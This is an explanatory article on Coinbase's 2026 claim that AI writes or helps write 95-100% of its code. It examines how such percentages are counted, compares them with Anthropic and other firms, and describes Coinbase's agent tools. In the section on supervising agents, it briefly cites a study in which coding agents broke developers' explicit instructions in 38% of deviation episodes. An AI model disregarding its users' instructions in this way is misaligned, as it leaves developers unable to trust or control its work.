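# Coinbase's statement that AI helps write over 95% of its code

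## What Coinbase said, and who said it

Coinbase is an American company that runs an exchange for cryptocurrencies, which are digital currencies, such as bitcoin, whose transfers are recorded on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. In July 2026 Rob Witoff, the executive who ran its internal engineering platform, said in an interview that probably 95% to 100% of the company's code is now written "by or with LLMs". A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is trained on text and code and produces both on request. Coinbase had cut about 700 jobs two months earlier, which is part of why the figure matters to people outside software engineering.

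### Why the code matters

Customers can leave their coins with Coinbase much as they would leave cash in a bank. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the assets on its platform totaled $246 billion in the second quarter of 2026, down from $294 billion the quarter before. Coinbase attributed the fall mostly to investors leaving bitcoin exchange-traded funds, for which it is the main custodian. In its third-quarter results, Coinbase (2026) said its holdings made up 12.5% of the world's cryptocurrency by value. Brian Armstrong, its co-founder and chief executive, said in the same results that no other company stores more.

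Coinbase also runs a market. In the third quarter, customers made $135 billion of spot trades, where the coin itself changes hands, according to The Block's *Coinbase Q3 net income jumps 66% as prediction markets gain traction* (2026). They also traded roughly $986 billion in derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of something else. Quarterly revenue was $1.22 billion.

Software does the routine work behind those numbers. It matches buyers with sellers, keeps the balances and sends coins off the exchange. If it sends them to the wrong address, there is generally no bank that can recall them. Thieves know this, and the episode page for Cheeky Pint's August 2025 podcast interview, *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong on bitcoin going to $1 million*, lists a segment on the company's fight with North Korean hackers.

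Coinbase also can't protect itself by leaving working code alone. In *Rob Witoff, Coinbase Head of Platform*, a 2026 interview with the website Securities.io, Witoff explained that the company supports more than 50 blockchain networks, each with its own upgrades and rule changes to keep up with. He added that a new coin or a shift in public mood can multiply demand by ten or a hundred within minutes.

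Coinbase also answers to regulators. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission both have a claim to regulate crypto markets, and in July 2026 Congress was still debating the CLARITY Act, a bill meant to settle the rules. Armstrong told analysts during Coinbase's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings AMA Call* (2026) that the company already did many of the things the bill would require. In Europe, Coinbase's derivatives business holds a licence from the Cypriot regulator, and customers must pass a suitability check before they can trade derivatives. Code has to enforce that check, so a careless edit could put Coinbase in breach of its duties even if no one lost money.

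### One small change, from bug to merge

The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from a single repair. Suppose a customer in Chicago types "1,000" into the box for a dollar withdrawal and receives one dollar, because the program reads only the part before the comma. This case is invented, but bugs like it are common.

The faulty line is in a repository, which stores source code and the history of its changes. An engineer opens a copy of the code, finds the line that reads the box, and adds an instruction to remove commas before the program interprets the number.

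The engineer could use AI for this in several ways. The engineer might type the fix while an LLM suggests the end of each line, or might describe the fault to an LLM and paste in the reply. The engineer might also give the whole job to a coding agent, which is an LLM run in a loop with tools so that it can read files, write code, run tests and correct itself. The agent would search the repository for the line, rewrite it, and write a test that inputs "1,000" and checks that the result is one thousand. If the test failed, the agent would use the error message to try again. Cursor, a code editor with built-in LLMs, supports all three approaches.

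Before the fix reaches customers, the engineer or the agent puts it in a pull request (PR), a set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the main code. People or AI systems then check the pull request, a step called code review.

A reviewer might remember that a customer in Berlin writes one and a half as "1,5". The fix for Chicago removes the comma, which turns that into 15 and makes a German withdrawal ten times too large. The test still passed because it covered only American numbers. Whoever opened the pull request changes it to handle both conventions, the reviewer approves it, and someone merges it, adding it to the main code from which the company builds its product. A count of who wrote each line would leave out the reviewer's work.

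### The statement of 14 July 2026

On 14 July 2026, Witoff told Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news outlet, that "probably somewhere between 95% and 100%" of Coinbase's code is written "by or with LLMs". He also said that all staff use AI daily.

Cointelegraph's headline is firmer than Witoff's words. "Probably," "somewhere between" and a range that goes up to "everything" suggest that he was estimating, not reporting a measurement. The words "or with" matter even more. The Chicago fix would count toward his figure if an agent did the whole job and, on a natural reading, also if an LLM only finished one line for an engineer who knew what to type.

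So the figure comes from one executive's spoken estimate to one trade outlet. Coinbase lists the channels it uses to give investors important information, which include regulatory filings, press releases, public calls, its blog, its LinkedIn page and even Armstrong's personal feed on X, but not interviews with Cointelegraph. That is no reason to think Witoff was wrong, but it does make his range less authoritative than a number in a company filing.

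Witoff was in a good position to know. He led security and infrastructure at Coinbase from 2014 to 2017, according to Blockworks' *Crypto Hiring*, then left to start Unit 410, a company that builds systems for keeping crypto offline to protect it from theft. Coinbase bought Unit 410 in 2024 and brought him back that December as head of platform, with a seat on the executive team. Earlier, he had worked on navigation software for NASA's Dawn and Rosetta missions and on security at Google.

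A platform team looks after the shared systems and tools that a company's other engineers use to build its products. Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, singled out his concern for "developer productivity and empowerment" when she announced the appointment. His job makes the estimate more credible in one respect, but less so in another, because a high figure for AI use reflects well on the person who supplies the tools.

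Witoff was head of platform when he spoke to Cointelegraph, but some reports from September 2026 call him chief technology officer. A-Team Insight's *Coinbase Appoints Builder Witoff as CTO* covered the promotion. The speaker biography on ELC's *Rob Witoff*, a page run by an association of engineering leaders, also gives the new title and describes duties similar to his old ones, covering the core platform, developer productivity and security. Accounts that say Coinbase's chief technology officer gave the 95% figure in July are using his later title.

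Coinbase does not seem to have repeated the range in an official document or withdrawn it. Sixteen days after the interview, Armstrong and chief financial officer Alesia Haas took analysts' questions on the second-quarter call. One analyst asked about AI agents, but as customers, and whether their lack of brand loyalty would force Coinbase to compete on price. The highlights of the third-quarter results, published in October, cover topics from trading share to subscriber numbers, but not how the company writes its code.

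The closest thing to an update came in late November, when Coinbase said that dedicated AI agents review every line of code before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Says AI Agents Review Every Line Before Code Deployment*. The statement included no new percentage for how much code AI helps write. Witoff told Securities.io of hundredfold growth in the company's use of agents but gave no starting figure.

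### How AI use became compulsory

Witoff's second claim, that everyone at Coinbase uses AI daily, describes the result of a company campaign. Cesmat and Venkatramani write in *Tools for Developer Productivity at Coinbase*, a post on the company's site, that Coinbase began working with the makers of Cursor in the summer of 2024. Before then, some teams had used LLMs for one-off jobs, such as moving old code to a new system. Adopting Cursor was the first attempt to change how the whole company planned, built and tested software.

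An internal team connected Cursor to the code-hosting service GitHub and the task tracker Linear, and trained engineers to choose between models for different kinds of work. By February 2025 every engineer at Coinbase had used Cursor, though that would include anyone who had opened it only once. But most of the company's developers came to prefer it to other editors. Engineering leaders also began to receive monthly figures on AI use alongside counts of bugs and incidents.

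Armstrong gave a rougher account of the same period on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, in a segment headed "Brian's AI coding mandate". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) retold the story for Fortune in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*. Coinbase had bought company-wide licences for Cursor and for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, and Armstrong heard that getting every engineer started could take several quarters. He "went rogue", as he put it, and told all of them on Slack to set up the tools by the end of the week. Anyone who had not done so would have to meet him on Saturday to explain why.

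Armstrong remembered telling them, "You don't have to use it every day yet"; regular use could wait for training. On the Saturday call he found "a couple people" who had not complied, according to the fuller quotation in Business Today (2025). Some had an excuse, such as having just come back from a trip, but those without one "got fired". Armstrong conceded that this was heavy-handed and that not everyone at Coinbase had agreed with it, but he thought it had made clear that AI was important.

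Very few people evidently lost their jobs this way, perhaps one or two if "a couple" is close to literal. The story rests on Armstrong's word, as Coinbase did not immediately answer Fortune's request for comment.

The public accounts do not establish when the order was given. The Block's *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase's daily code is AI-generated* (2025) put it in August 2025, but that is when Armstrong told the story, and the published quotations give no date for the events. If every engineer had used Cursor by February, an ultimatum to people who had never set it up makes most sense before then, and may be how the company reached that mark. But the order may have come later, if the holdouts were new hires or people who had tried Cursor but not Copilot.

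The order was partly at odds with what Coinbase's own engineers were writing. Cesmat and Venkatramani warned against expecting every team to adopt LLMs for coding, because the tools suited some work far better than other work and a senior engineer might rightly spend weeks finding the correct fix. They wanted managers to look at results. Witoff took a position between theirs and Armstrong's. He told Securities.io that leaders have to push adoption from the top and use the tools themselves, then give their best people a budget and not interfere.

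Coinbase's chief executive has dismissed people for not setting up AI tools, and managers see usage figures every month, so engineers have good reason to keep an LLM open whether or not it helps with the task at hand. The high July 2026 figure for code written "with" LLMs therefore partly measures obedience. The size of that effect is unknown, but it has probably shrunk as the models have improved and engineers have had less reason to avoid them.

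In September 2025, Armstrong wrote on X that "not all areas of the business can use AI-generated code". Ten months later, Witoff gave a range that implied at most 5% of the code was written without LLMs. Coinbase may have allowed AI-generated code in most of the restricted areas by then, or those areas may account for very little of the code it writes. The two men may also have been describing different things, since an engineer can write code with an LLM's help where the company would not accept code that the LLM had generated.

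## What the 95% figure counts

The AI-written share is the percentage of code credited to AI under a stated way of counting. The denominator is all the code in some pool, and the numerator is the part of that pool credited to AI. A company has to define both to calculate the share, and the phrase "by or with LLMs" only partly does so.

### What goes into the fraction

Lines are the usual unit, because a repository already records which lines each change added or removed. But a line often has two authors. If an engineer types the first ten characters of a forty-character line and an LLM supplies the rest, a company that counts lines has to credit the whole line to one of them. Counting characters credits 25% to the engineer and 75% to the LLM. A company can also count commits (the saved steps that make up a repository's history) or pull requests, but these are much coarser units, since a one-line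 correction and a 900-line feature count the same.

Which code is counted matters even more than the unit. Suppose a company has 10 million lines from before LLMs, adds 10,000 lines a week and deletes none, and AI writes 70% of the additions. After a year, AI has written about 3.5% of the codebase, or 364,000 of 10.52 million lines. The company could accurately say AI wrote 70% of its new code or 3.5% of its whole codebase. Witoff almost certainly meant new code. Coinbase was already writing software when he first worked there in 2014, so LLMs can't have written 95% of its whole codebase unless it has since replaced nearly all of its older code.

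The figure also depends on when the code is counted. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, a critique of how companies assess these tools, cites a study of 400 developers who accepted only a third of the LLM suggestions they saw. Developers later discard some of the code they accept. Merged code is the best basis for a claim about a company's product, but it excludes scripts that engineers run once and discard, many of which LLMs write.

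Finally, the figure depends on whether code counts only when AI produced the text or whenever AI took any part in the work, and Witoff's phrase covers both.

### A week of 10,000 lines

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. In one week, a company's people and agents change 10,000 lines of code. Agents create pull requests containing 6,000 of those lines, and people rewrite 500 of the 6,000 before merging. People open the pull requests containing the other 4,000. Of these, AI writes 1,500, people write 2,000 with AI help, and people write 500 without it.

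| | Lines changed | AI's text | People's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-created pull requests | 6,000 | 5,500 | 500 |
| People's pull requests, with AI help | 3,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| People's pull requests, by hand | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |

If the company counts every line where AI was involved, it gets 6,000 + 3,500 = 9,500 lines, or 95% "by or with" AI. If it counts only text that AI produced, it gets 5,500 + 1,500 = 7,000 lines, or 70%, and if it counts the lines in agent-created pull requests, it gets 60%. All three figures are correct, but someone who assumed from the 95% figure that people typed only the other 5%, or 500 lines, would be off by a factor of six, because people typed 3,000.

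Counting pull requests instead of lines gives another percentage. If agents created 45 of that week's 60 pull requests, their share would be 75%, even though those 45 contained only 60% of the lines. The two shares differ because the agents' pull requests averaged about 133 lines and the people's about 267.

From the 95% "by or with" share alone, we can conclude that AI produced at most 95% of the text, but we can't infer a useful minimum. A company could reach the same 95% if its engineers typed nearly everything and let an LLM finish a word here and there.

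### How AI gets the credit

The invented week specifies exactly who wrote what. Real companies have to infer this from records, mostly editor logs or labels on commits.

A code editor can log each suggestion that an engineer accepts. The log omits code that the engineer copies from a chatbot in a browser, and it may still attribute text to the LLM after the engineer has rewritten it. Agents make the log even less reliable. Jonathan Barazany, head of AI at Nayax, explains in *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* (2026) that the "lines accepted" counters in popular coding tools date from a time when engineers accepted or rejected one suggestion at a time. When an agent works by itself, every line it writes counts as accepted. If the plan turns out to be wrong and the engineer discards all 500 lines, the count doesn't go down.

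Barazany used commit labels instead. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes a commit, it adds a note naming Claude as co-author to the commit message. His scripts found this note on 65% of commits in a trial with 30 to 40 engineers. He thinks the true figure was nearer 80%, because some engineers had Claude write the code but made the commit themselves out of habit, which left the note off. That estimate relies on what they told him when he asked.

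He calls the 65% a floor, which is right for the share of commits in which Claude took part but not for the share of text it wrote. The note applies to the whole commit, including anything the engineer typed. In the invented week, AI wrote 70% of the lines, but labels on all AI-assisted work would cover 95%. If everyone forgot the label on the pull requests that people opened, the labels would cover 60%. Labels can therefore overstate or understate how much AI wrote, and the size of the error depends on people's habits.

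In Syntax's podcast interview *Is Coinbase Really Writing Half Their Code With AI?* (2025), Kyle Cesmat, who leads the team that helps Coinbase's engineers use AI, said the company's rule is that AI's work should always be credited. He was thinking largely of responsibility, since developers still answer for code that an LLM writes for them. The rule is easy to follow when an agent works in the background and opens its own pull request, but harder when an engineer presses Tab to accept AI's completion of a line, which Cesmat said people at Coinbase also did.

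### Coinbase's percentages in order

Coinbase's figures from April 2025 to July 2026 rise from under a fifth to nearly everything.

| When | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 18% | Probably lines | A chart that Armstrong shared |
| September 2025 | About 40% | Lines added or deleted each day | Armstrong, with the unit from Cesmat |
| Early 2026 | Over 50% | Probably lines | Unclear |
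| Mid-2026 | 75% | Pull requests created by agents | A customer story on Cursor's website |
| July 2026 | Probably 95% to 100% | Code written "by or with" LLMs | Witoff's interview |

The 18% figure is approximate. Particle News, a news aggregator, took it from a chart that Armstrong shared when he announced the 40% figure on X on 3 September 2025. The Block reported that he wanted more than 50% by October.

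The unit became public another month later, when Cesmat told Syntax that the 40% referred to lines added or deleted. Cesmat connected this with a common complaint that engineers shouldn't just keep adding code to a codebase. The company's own description of the measure is a little ambiguous, because Cesmat and Venkatramani define it as AI-generated lines "relative to human-generated code". Read literally, 40% would mean 40 AI lines for every 100 human ones, or about 29% of the total. Armstrong's wording, 40% of daily code, suggests AI's share of all code, which is probably what both descriptions mean.

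The figure for early 2026 is consistent with the same post's forecast that AI would overtake people by the end of 2025. It does not show whether Coinbase reached 50% by October, as Armstrong had hoped.

The 75% figure uses a different unit, pull requests created, which would include any that reviewers later rejected. It doesn't measure their length. The figure appears in a customer story that Cursor published about Coinbase, so both companies had reason to pick an impressive number. Witoff's range uses another measure, which counts all the code that AI had any part in.

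So a graph of the five figures would be misleading. In the invented week, switching from counting only the text AI wrote to counting code written "by or with" AI adds 25 percentage points without anyone working differently. Some of the apparent growth between early 2026 and July could come from that change in definition.

Some of the increase is surely real, though. In October 2025 Cesmat described agents picking up tickets, which are written descriptions of tasks, and doing the work in the background. He said it would be great if agents could handle 60% of tickets this way, and called this the future Coinbase was aiming for. By the middle of 2026 agents were creating 75% of pull requests. Tickets and pull requests are different units, but this is a big change in less than a year, and AI's share of the code's text very likely rose with it. That share was plausibly around 70% to 90% of new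 lines by July 2026, but this is only a guess, since none of the five figures gives it directly.

Cointelegraph also made the rise from 40% to over 95% look about twice as fast as it was. It dated the 40% figure to February 2026, five months before Witoff's interview, but Armstrong had given it in September 2025, ten months before the interview.

### Tests, migrations and deletions

Even with the unit fixed, some kinds of work fit the notion badly.

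Tests can raise AI's share of the code without changing the code that customers run. Cesmat said they made up a large part of Coinbase's early AI-written code. The company set minimum standards for teams that wanted to use AI tools, including how much of their code their tests had to cover, and teams below the minimum used Cursor to write the missing tests. If an agent adds 2,000 lines of tests to the invented week, AI's share rises from 70% to 75% (9,000 of 12,000 lines), but the code that customers run stays the same. Tests are worth having and belong in the count, but a share that rises because of them doesn't show that AI has moved into the more sensitive parts of the product. Cesmat also pointed out that high coverage doesn't mean the tests are accurate.

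Migrations can change the number much more. Suppose an agent has to rename a function that appears on 10,000 lines. It would probably run an ordinary search-and-replace tool rather than rewrite each line itself. Adding those lines to the original week makes 20,000 changed lines. If the agent gets credit for what the tool did, AI's share is 17,000 out of 20,000, or 85%. If the tool's lines stay in the total but AI gets no credit for them, the share is 7,000 out of 20,000, or 35%. Wes Bos, one of Syntax's hosts, said that when he asked people at Google about their high percentage, they told him they were just converting web apps to a newer version of the Angular framework. That is hearsay, but such a job could account for most of the lines counted.

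Coinbase's measure also counts deleted lines, which leads to even stranger results. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* gives the example of replacing 2,000 lines of tangled logic with 200 clean ones. A company that counts additions would record 200 lines of work, and one that tracks the size of its codebase would record a loss of 1,800. Coinbase would record 2,200, which at least includes both the additions and the deletions. But if an engineer decides to remove the old code and an agent deletes it, AI gets credit for "writing" 2,000 lines that no longer exist. Version-control software also usually records a changed line as one deletion and one addition, so the comma fix for the customer in Chicago would count as at least two lines.

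### What a "90%" claim meant at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case of a company running into difficulty with this kind of figure. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

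*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimates that AI writes around 50% of merged lines across the company, and about 90% on a minority of teams. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone runs once, the share would be closer to 90% than to 50%. These are an outsider's estimates, but they suggest that the figure for one company can differ by tens of percentage points between two reasonable definitions of "code".

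The gap remained in January 2026. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had put the share of AI-written code across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%.

Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code. *When AI builds itself* reports that this estimate included scripts and experimental code, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code that no person wrote by hand.

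Redwood Research concluded that people should put little weight on an executive's off-the-cuff percentages and more on specific claims in formal documents. Witoff's range is also an executive's spoken estimate, so the same advice applies. But his phrase "by or with" is more careful than Amodei's description, and people who dropped "or with" when repeating it caused much of the confusion.

Anthropic later gave a figure of more than 90%, for September 2026, in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives the wording as contributions to the codebase. Even in the prospectus, the company did not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. It could be a line, an edit or a set of changes.

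Anthropic also published a different measure that is more helpful for understanding Coinbase's figure. The company rated how much of its AI research and development Claude was doing, using a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. Claude led 26% of the work as of August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It collaborated with people on more than 90% and did none of the work fully autonomously. If Anthropic had described its research in Witoff's terms, it could have said that more than 90% of it was done by or with Claude.

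The 26% and the 90% of code don't conflict. Research and development also involves deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean, and Claude can write nearly all the code for a project that a person is leading. AI can therefore write a very high share of the code while people direct most of the work. Whether this is true at Coinbase depends on how its engineers and agents divide their tasks, which can't be determined from the share of lines AI writes.

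### Other companies' percentages

Thubron collected many other companies' figures in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* and warned that they are not always comparable. Google's figure was 75%, up from 50% in late 2025. Snap reported that AI generates more than 65% of its new code. Robinhood, which like Coinbase runs a trading platform, estimated around 50%, and Airbnb 60%.

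Microsoft's 20% to 30% looks low beside the other figures, but Satya Nadella, its chief executive, was talking about code inside the company's repositories, which sounds more like the existing codebase than the week's new work. He also said that it was "written by software", which could include code generators that don't use AI. Nolan dates Nadella's estimate to April 2025, so it is well over a year old.

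The closest match to Witoff's claim is from Chime, a financial technology company, where AI-assisted development rose from 29% to 84% of shipped code in four months. The share of assisted code can rise this quickly because engineers only have to start using the tool, not hand over most of the writing to it. The same could easily happen at Coinbase, where Armstrong made AI tools compulsory.

Coinbase is at least 11 points ahead of Chime on Chime's terms. Its figure is also 30 points higher than Snap's, but those two aren't comparable, because the company in the invented week would report 70% using Snap's wording and 95% using Witoff's.

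Outside researchers can't see companies' editor logs, so they have to judge from the code. Nolan mentions a study in the journal *Science* that examined Python functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) on GitHub and found that AI had written about 29% of those from the United States. The study appeared in January 2026, the same month as Cherny's "pretty much 100%". It covered a broad population of programmers and counted functions, so it doesn't contradict what AI companies report about themselves, but it does suggest that those companies were far from typical.

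### Whether lines are worth counting

Coinbase's own managers have largely stopped using lines of code as a measure. Cesmat and Venkatramani wrote that the company first measured the percentage of AI-written code "for lack of a better metric" and was starting to look at token usage instead. Tokens are the small chunks of text that LLMs read and write, and each engineer's usage is easy to record. But token counts measure consumption, and Cesmat told Syntax that a new tool might come along that uses twice as many.

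Chintan Turakhia, a senior director of engineering at Coinbase, was blunter in Cursor's story: "Every new line of code is a risk." He said the company should not give people an incentive to write more, and he prefers to measure the time from an idea to a working feature. Turakhia called lines of code an input, whereas Cesmat had called them an output. Both descriptions make sense, because lines are the output of a programmer's work and an input to the product, which is all that customers care about.

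His worry about incentives is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* applies it to software developers, who make smaller commits and split their tickets if managers track them. Coinbase had a target for the AI-written share of its code, and its engineering leaders received monthly figures on AI use. The simplest way to raise that share is to have an LLM write more code, whether or not anyone needs it.

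Redwood Research made a similar point about Anthropic. Because AI makes low-value code so easy to write, people produce a lot of it, which raises AI's share of the code while adding little to what they accomplish. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive as without it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives examples from his workplace. Colleagues have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one check. They would not have written any of this by hand.

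AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025 that randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, ten developers who had tasks of both kinds added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa uses a central estimate of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing the invented week's 7,000 AI lines by 1.83 gives the equivalent of about 3,800 human ones. AI's share of the text then falls from 70% to 56%, or to between 48% and 66% across the trial's range. This is rough, because the trial compared whole pull requests and used models that are now old. Still, adjusting for wordiness could noticeably lower any AI share based on lines.

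The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), however, argues in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code* that lines of code are sometimes a reasonable sign of productivity. Before agents, he says, 200 lines of finished, debugged code was an extremely good day, and 50 or 60 was more usual. If an engineer can now produce a thousand a day, that is a real improvement, as long as the code is equally well tested and easy to maintain. He thinks agents can meet that condition, but only when used by someone with a lot of skill and experience.

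This seems right, but it supports counting how much code an engineer produces. Witoff's figure is a share, which can reach 95% while total output doubles, stays flat or falls. A line count also doesn't measure whether Willison's condition is met. He worries that features have become so easy to add that software can lose its coherence, because nobody has to ask any longer whether an idea is worth a week's work. He can produce code a hundred times faster than before, but he can't keep a hundred times as much of it in his head, which is his main reason for thinking that companies still need teams of engineers.

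## Written by AI or with AI: who does what

Witoff's phrase "by or with LLMs" covers at least four ways of working, which differ mostly in what they leave to the person.

| | What the AI does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a line | Suggests the next few words or lines | Finds the right place, decides on the fix, accepts or rejects each suggestion |
| One agent in the editor | Searches the code, edits it and runs tests | Chooses the task, checks the plan, steps in when the agent goes wrong |
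| Several agents in parallel | Works on several tasks at once | Divides the work, checks each result, sorts out clashes |
| Request to pull request | Turns a message into a finished pull request | Makes the request, tries the result, approves it |

Coinbase's figure for pull requests doesn't separate these categories well. Agents created 75% of its pull requests by mid-2026, but an agent can open one from an editor or from Slack, the company's chat program, so the figure could include work from any of the bottom three rows.

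### One engineer with one LLM

Line completion leaves the most work to the person. In the Chicago fix, the engineer finds the faulty line and identifies the comma as the problem before the LLM suggests anything. Cesmat told Syntax that this mode probably gives developers the finest control over their code.

An engineer who uses an agent in the editor hands over the searching and typing, and decides how much else to hand over. In Cursor's Plan Mode, the agent lists its intended steps, and she can correct them before it edits anything. Cesmat said engineers could also let the agent develop the code without specifying how. A count of AI-written lines would not show which approach the engineer took.

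Turakhia demonstrated the more careful approach on a podcast. *Chintan Turakhia's Playbook for AI Adoption at Coinbase* (Vo, 2026) describes how he gave an agent a table of Cursor usage and asked it to find natural groups of users. He read and approved its plan before it wrote the analysis. The agent separated people who gave agents large tasks from people who preferred line completion, with other groups for those who did both and those who hardly used AI. The table held invented data, so we can't infer anything about Coinbase from the group sizes. Still, Turakhia wanted the analysis so he could coach each group differently, which suggests that his engineers use AI in quite different ways.

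Supervising an agent can take real effort. tianpan.co (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions that examined episodes where the agent departed from what the developer wanted. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes. The developer had to notice the problem and object in more than 91% of the episodes with a recorded outcome.

### Mux and several agents at once

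An engineer with one agent spends a lot of time waiting for it. The engineer can start a second agent in the meantime, but it's risky for both to edit the same copy of the code. One may run its tests while the other is halfway through a change, so the test results reflect a mix of their edits that nobody intended.

A person who shares a copy of the code with an agent has the same problem. As tianpan.co points out, the person may read a file and start typing while the agent changes something that the file depends on. Each edit is valid by itself, so no tool reports an error, but together they are wrong.

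A Coinbase engineer built Mux to get around this. Rodi and Wolf explain in *Coding Had a Concurrency Problem*, a May 2026 post on Coinbase's blog, that Mux gives each agent its own worktree, branch and terminal. A worktree is a folder with its own working copy of a repository's files. A branch is a separate line of changes that someone can later merge into the main code, and a terminal is a window for running commands. An agent in Mux can therefore edit files and run tests without disturbing the others.

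Mux began as a side project, and colleagues found it through Slack without any company campaign. By April 2026 it had more than 600 users, including some product managers and designers. Rodi and Wolf describe an engineer running three or four agents, perhaps one building a new service, one writing tests, one fixing a bug and one reorganizing old code. According to Cursor's customer story, five to seven agents are common. The engineer decides what each agent should do, reviews its finished work, sends back comments and merges the result.

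Separate folders don't stop agents from making incompatible decisions, though. Suppose one agent removes commas for the customer in Chicago while another makes the same box accept German decimals. If both change the same line, the version-control program will report a conflict when someone merges the second branch. If the changes are in different files, it may report no conflict, and the Berlin customer's withdrawal can come out ten times too large. UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* list the belief that separate worktrees eliminate coordination conflicts as a common misunderstanding.

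Agents can also do the same work twice. Dipankar Sarkar ran 32 agents at once, either without coordination, with advisory locks that let agents claim a task, or with locks plus a shared record of finished work. *Before the Pull Request* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, describes the result as a "78% waste problem". Coinbase's engineers probably waste much less, because they run far fewer agents and choose the tasks themselves, but the experiment shows why dividing the work well is an important part of their job.

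An agent can also help divide the work. *Automating Figma-to-Code at Coinbase*, by Moreira and Mathew, describes a system that turns designs from the drawing program Figma into working pages. The agent studies screenshots of the design, writes a plan for each component, and waits for an engineer to approve it. It then creates the basic folders and empty placeholders before starting one worker per component. Each worker opens its own pull request.

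Before the agent started, engineers chose a complete, real feature for it to imitate, which Moreira and Mathew consider by far the most important ingredient. They also wrote reusable prompts and a rules document that included a 13-step checklist for pages. The agent followed these patterns well, but people still had to correct business logic that depended on specialist knowledge, adjust spacing and labels, and allow for the quirks of other services. They sometimes had to add tests for unusual cases too. Such a system could miss, for example, that a comma in a number means different things in Chicago and Berlin.

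### From a Slack message to a test build

Forge, Coinbase's in-house coding agent, can do most of the work on a request by itself. Linear's *Coinbase’s bet on agent-first development* describes the process. If someone posted the Chicago customer's complaint in a Slack channel, an automated workflow would turn the message into an issue in the Linear task tracker, with a label, a size and an assignee. Forge would then draft a fix, open a pull request and post it in Slack for review.

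According to ZenML's *Transforming Product Development with AI-First Workflows and Agent Orchestration* (2026), a summary of a talk by Turakhia, Forge reports its progress in Slack and links to a web page where several people can join the session. It can work across multiple repositories. When it finishes, it supplies a one-off build of the mobile app that the engineer can try on a phone while other agents check the code. Turakhia said a request could produce a pull request and a build in 12 minutes, according to Arize's *How Coinbase Wallet built an agent-first product development lifecycle*, another account of the talk.

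When people check the product instead of the code, they are likely to find different mistakes. The engineer who tries the build would type "1,000", see one thousand dollars and reasonably think the bug was gone. In the earlier version of this story, a reviewer caught the German problem by reading the code, but someone testing the app in Chicago has less reason to think of it. Testing a build can, however, reveal a button that has slipped off the screen, which is hard to see in the code.

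Earlier in 2026, people had to handle more of the steps. Vo describes a predecessor to Forge called Claude bot. Turakhia demonstrated it with a spoken complaint that numbers weren't appearing in a trade form. An LLM transcribed and summarized the recording, and he could check the summary before creating a ticket. He then typed a command that named the ticket and the repository. The agent started work, but the episode didn't show a finished pull request. With Forge, the workflow creates the ticket, and an engineer can begin with an ordinary message.

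Forge can do more than small repairs. ZenML reports that a skeptical engineer used it to investigate a copying problem on Android phones, and it found a complicated bug that was causing blank screens. By the team's own estimate, finding the bug by traditional debugging would have taken weeks. Public accounts of Forge come mostly from Turakhia himself or from companies with tools to sell.

Forge opened to all of Coinbase's engineers in April 2026, but that summer Claude Code was still the most used tool among the 2,500 engineers who used coding tools of this kind, Turakhia said in *How Firms Like Coinbase Are Building Coding Agents*. He said engineers chose between the two based on personal preference. Claude Code normally runs at an engineer's direction, so much of the code in Witoff's figure probably came from people supervising agents closely rather than posting requests in Slack.

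Some agents can start work without being asked. In *CEEcil*, Devlin describes an agent that follows approved Slack channels for one engineering team and joins discussions when it has something useful to add. It once fixed a bug in its own memory system, wrote the tests and opened the pull request. It can't merge its own work, so a person has to. The aim is to have a proposed fix ready for the on-call engineer to review when something breaks at 4:30 in the morning.

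Linear describes something similar at a larger scale. Engineers wake up to pull requests that agents drafted overnight, review them and start ten or fifteen more. Then they work on "the complicated stuff" themselves. But ZenML says that Turakhia's team now uses two roles for its builders, and that neither involves writing code directly. The complicated stuff may be mostly design and investigation, but the two accounts are not fully consistent.

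### Correcting the plan instead of the code

Engineers using Forge still had to move between tools and arrange the steps themselves. Tracer Bullet is Turakhia's attempt to connect those steps when someone already knows what to build. It passes the work through a series of specialized agents.

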